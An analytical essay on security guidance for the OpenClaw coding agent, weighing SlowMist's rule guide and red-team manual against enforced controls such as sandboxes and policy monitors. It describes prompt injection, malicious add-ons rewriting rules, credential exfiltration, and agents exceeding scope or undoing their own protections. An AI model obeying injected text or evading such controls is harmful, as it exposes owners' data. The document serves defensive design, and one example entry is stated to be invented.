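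Owners also get little feedback about which written rules will work. Yan (2026), in *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny*, studied the instruction files that developers write for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. In 481 public files, only about 4% to 16% of the security rules found by the search method had a matching built-in control. A rule against running one named command had a match, but an equally firm rule against saving secrets in shared code did not, because no built-in control can read the code and recognise a secret. Yan calls such a file a "write-only channel" because the developer gets no feedback after writing a rule. The sample was not random and concerned another product, but an owner who sends SlowMist's guide to an agent has the same problem. The agent may reply that it has installed everything, but the owner cannot tell from this which rules depend on the agent's judgement.

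A checklist that agents read also resembles the attack it is meant to prevent. One red line forbids the agent from blindly following installation instructions in outside documents, but the guide is itself such a document. An automated scan on skills.sh, a directory of agent add-ons, flagged an add-on based on the guide because it tells the agent to fetch and read third-party text. SlowMist acknowledges that a malicious add-on could also tamper with the guide's text and convince the agent that the rules had changed.

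Copies made without malice can also go out of date. The repost by huamu668 contains version 2.7, which SlowMist has since archived as a legacy version. An owner should download the version that matches their release of OpenClaw directly from SlowMist, read it before giving it to the agent, and keep a fingerprint of the file somewhere the agent cannot write to.

A few of the guide's controls, such as file permissions and a lock on the audit script, don't rely on the model's judgement. SlowMist locks the script because it runs with root rights every night, so anyone who altered it would gain permanent access to the machine. But an agent with root rights can generally undo protections on its own machine, so these controls are weaker than the same limits enforced from another computer or by a sandbox.

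### What the test manual teaches each side

SlowMist's companion manual, *OpenClaw Security Validation & Red Teaming Guide*, has five cases on manipulating the model, seven on damaging or taking over the computer, three on payments and cryptocurrency, and four on logs and recovery. Each case has steps and an expected result, and 13 of the 19 also explain the attack or the principle behind the defence.

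The manual leaves out real malicious package names, web addresses and payment addresses. SlowMist says it omitted them because some models might misinterpret them due to their training data, and it suggests that testers find known dangerous targets themselves. It doesn't mention keeping this information from attackers. Attackers could still use much of the remaining text as a first attempt at an attack.

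The manual probably helps a skilled attacker little, since the techniques are well known. It helps a beginner more, because it puts varied attacks in one place, with wording to try and a description of how a protected agent should respond. Its recommended controls are less useful to attackers. *Then there is prompt injection, a malicious email,* (2026) drew on Reddit and GitHub posts to collect 543 suggestions for protecting OpenClaw, so attackers could already read plenty of such advice.

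The manual gives owners the tests that most agent checklists lack, but some are risky to run. Several tell the agent to do something that would damage the computer if the control failed, whereas DISA's rules for military checks forbid any step that changes a setting. SlowMist recommends a safe test environment but also allows cautious use on a working system. Some expected results also conflict with the guide. Version 2.7 requires the agent to stop and ask before any red-line command, but several tests count only an outright refusal as a pass, so an agent that followed the guide exactly could fail them.

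### Evidence beyond popularity

MeshKore's directory entry *openclaw-security-practice-guide* (2026) lists 2,754 stars for the guide in May 2026. Stars indicate interest, but they don't measure installations or attacks. Kunpeng's product documentation, *Mandatory Manual Confirmation for All Critical/High-Risk Operations*, contains a nearly identical list of dangerous commands, so other publishers apparently find the list worth reusing. In SciAI's *Equipping Your OpenClaw with a Suit of Armor*, one user reports that applying the guide raised a security score from 4.9 to 7.4, but the user did the scoring. SlowMist says that version 2.7 was extensively validated in production but gives no success rates.

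The only available measurement comes from a competitor's paper, *ClawKeeper* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), which compared its own protection system with seven existing ones, including SlowMist's guide. The researchers ran 20 attacks of each type on OpenClaw with the GLM-5 model. Two people judged whether each defence had blocked the attack without disrupting legitimate work.

| Type of attack | Blocked with SlowMist's guide | Best result among the other existing systems | Blocked with ClawKeeper |
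|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 45% | 65% | 90% |
| Leaks of passwords and other sensitive data | 70% | 55% | 85% |
| Tampering with configuration files | 60% | 65% | 90% |

The guide did better than the other existing systems at preventing leaks. But with 20 attacks, a result of 70% is compatible with a true rate from about 48% to 85%. Liu and colleagues didn't publish results for OpenClaw without any protection, so readers can't tell how many of these attacks the model would have refused anyway. They treated dangerous commands and malicious add-ons as outside the guide's scope, although version 2.7 has rules for both. Because every system faced the same attacks, the results don't show how the guide performs against someone who has read it.

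There is some evidence that written rules change what agents do. Yan cites research in which removing one sentence about an agent's permitted scope raised its rate of out-of-scope actions from zero to 17.1%. The guide may therefore help a hobbyist with a strong model and a server that holds nothing important, roughly the user SlowMist has in mind. The guide would be a poor choice for the dental practice. SlowMist says that production systems and anything involving real assets need a separate professional assessment, and a practice with patient records should not give its agent root rights at all.

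### Three versions of a rule about secrets

The entry on sending sensitive data out is a good one to rewrite because the damage is hard to undo and the agent needs some outside connections to be useful. *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (2026) tested six related agents on 205 cases, and three of its 13 attack categories involve obtaining credentials, gathering sensitive material or sending data out. The three versions below are illustrations. The first follows SlowMist's approach but doesn't use its wording or list of programs.

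> The agent must stop and ask its owner before using any program on this list to send a password, key or access token to an outside address. If in doubt, it must treat the command as forbidden.

An owner can add this in a minute, and it may prevent honest mistakes by the agent. But it covers only the programs someone thought to list, and SlowMist says its own red-line list can't be exhaustive. For anything not listed, the instruction to stop when in doubt relies on the model's judgement. *From Alignment to Access Control* (2026) calls this "Pretty Please" enforcement and advises against it wherever a hard mechanism is available. Ordinary software would enforce the same list deterministically, but the list would still be incomplete.

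The second version starts with the result the owner wants.

> Programs the agent runs can send data only to destinations the owner has approved. A firewall or sandbox that the agent cannot change blocks everything else. This control is deterministic. To test it, the owner should choose a harmless web page that is not on the approved list, confirm that it opens on another computer, and then request it from inside the agent's sandbox. That request must fail and appear in the log, while a request from the sandbox to an approved address must work. The owner should repeat the test after every update. The agent can still send a secret to an approved destination, so the owner should keep secrets the agent does not need outside the sandbox and approve individual addresses instead of whole services.

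Products already enforce limits of this kind. NVIDIA's *What Is the Simplest Way to Add Privacy and Security Controls* (2026) describes NemoClaw, which runs OpenClaw in a sandbox, blocks connections to unlisted destinations, and asks the operator whether to approve them. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026), a review of OpenClaw's defences, notes that most of the other defences rely mainly on heuristics.

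A list of destinations treats a public newsletter and a stolen password alike. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, propose a finer rule, which a monitor outside the model applies before each action *a*:

Deny(*a*) :- ExternalSend(*a*), Tainted(*a*), HasSecret(*a*)

The symbol ":-" means "if", and the commas mean "and". The monitor blocks any action that sends something outside, depends on untrusted input and carries sensitive data. As in CaMeLoT, the labels pass from one step to the next. If an agent reads a stranger's document and a confidential file and then writes an email, the email inherits "tainted" from the document and "secret" from the file, so the monitor blocks it. The monitor allows an email that depends only on public documents. On the AgentDojo tests, the monitor resisted attacks about as well as information-flow control,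 which restricts where labelled data may go, and it let agents complete substantially more of their tasks. However, the rule depends on correct labels, so the monitor would let the first email through if nobody had marked the file as sensitive.

Some secrets may still reach an approved destination. A scanner could look for them but will miss some, so the scanner's entry suits tiered release. The product, dates and figures in the third version are invented.

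> Before a message leaves for an approved destination, a scanner searches it for secrets. It holds any suspicious message until the owner decides whether to send it. This control is probabilistic. On 1 September 2026, version 4.2 missed 18 of 200 dummy secrets (9%) in tests of email, chat and file uploads. This entry and three sample tests are public. The other tests, the messages that got through and the details of unfixed gaps are restricted. The supplier receives the restricted material at once, and the gaps become public on 1 December 2026.

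| Version | What the defender gets | What the attacker gets |
|---|---|---|
| List of forbidden commands | A rule that takes a minute to add but may not work | The contents of the list, and so a good idea of what it omits |
| Outcome enforced outside the model | A limit that any owner can check, and a list of destinations to maintain | The knowledge that careful owners limit destinations, but not which ones they approve |
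| Public entry with restricted tests | A measured failure rate, but only sample tests to run | The general design and the failure rate, but no message known to get through |

The second version should come first in a checklist because it helps defenders the most and gives up almost no secrecy. The third is worth the extra work only for the harm that remains. Someone has to vet readers, store the tests and replace any that leak, which may be too much work for a free guide whose introduction thanks a company team and three other contributors. Restricting SlowMist's existing 19 cases would not help much, since copies are already in circulation, but restriction could still protect new ones.

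### Rules for writing an entry

An entry should state the outcome first, then list commands as examples of what that outcome rules out. If SlowMist had begun with "no secret leaves this computer except for a destination the owner has approved", it would probably have noticed a conflict in version 2.7. One section forbids sending out passwords and keys, while another includes the credentials folder in the nightly online backup. The security scan on huamu668's repost rated it "Suspicious" partly for this reason. SlowMist suggests that concerned owners can have the agent encrypt the backup.

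Some outcomes have no fixed rule to enforce them. *ActPlane* (2026) found that 74% of statements in the instruction files of 64 popular projects depended on context that nobody could define in advance. It is also hard to verify that such a statement has been translated correctly into a formal rule, according to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), because ordinary language is ambiguous and the rule would have to agree with the text in every situation the agent might meet. A checklist should therefore label each control as deterministic or probabilistic, so that an owner knows which entries depend on the model. A deterministic control can still be incorrect, as *ToolGuardian* (2026) points out.

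An entry for a probabilistic control needs its failure rate, the date, the number of tests and the versions of the agent, the model and the control. A figure for OpenClaw means little without the model's name, given the range that Shan and colleagues found. More tests make the estimated rate more precise. In the invented entry, 18 misses in 200 tests are compatible with a true rate of about 6% to 14%, a much narrower range than Liu and colleagues' 20 attacks can give.

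The public text should leave out local thresholds used to detect attackers. SlowMist suggests that owners tell the agent to deploy version 2.7 "exactly as described", so many of them will run their audit at the same hour and report new files above the same size. The entry could instead explain how to choose the hour and the file size, and let each owner set them.

Tests of probabilistic controls need to vary. An agent that passes 19 fixed cases may only have learned to recognise those 19, especially if the manual was in its training data or is in its memory. *ToolGuardian* recommends scenarios from independent authors and mutation tests, in which a tester deliberately breaks a rule to see whether the test suite detects it. But owners can compare two products only if both faced the same cases, and *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (2026) says that researchers' hand-made scenarios already make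 defences hard to compare. Separate official and practice sets, like those of MLCommons, would allow both variation and comparison. A test should do no harm if the control fails, which usually means using dummy secrets and a disposable copy of the system.

Finally, a guide should pair each known gap with something the owner can do about it. SlowMist does this well in places. It tells owners of weak models to skip the full guide, use only a protection that the operating system enforces, and have a person inspect new add-ons. Version 2.7 also names a stronger arrangement that would remove one of its four limitations. If owners can't yet do anything about a gap, the publisher should tell the supplier first and set a date for telling everyone else.
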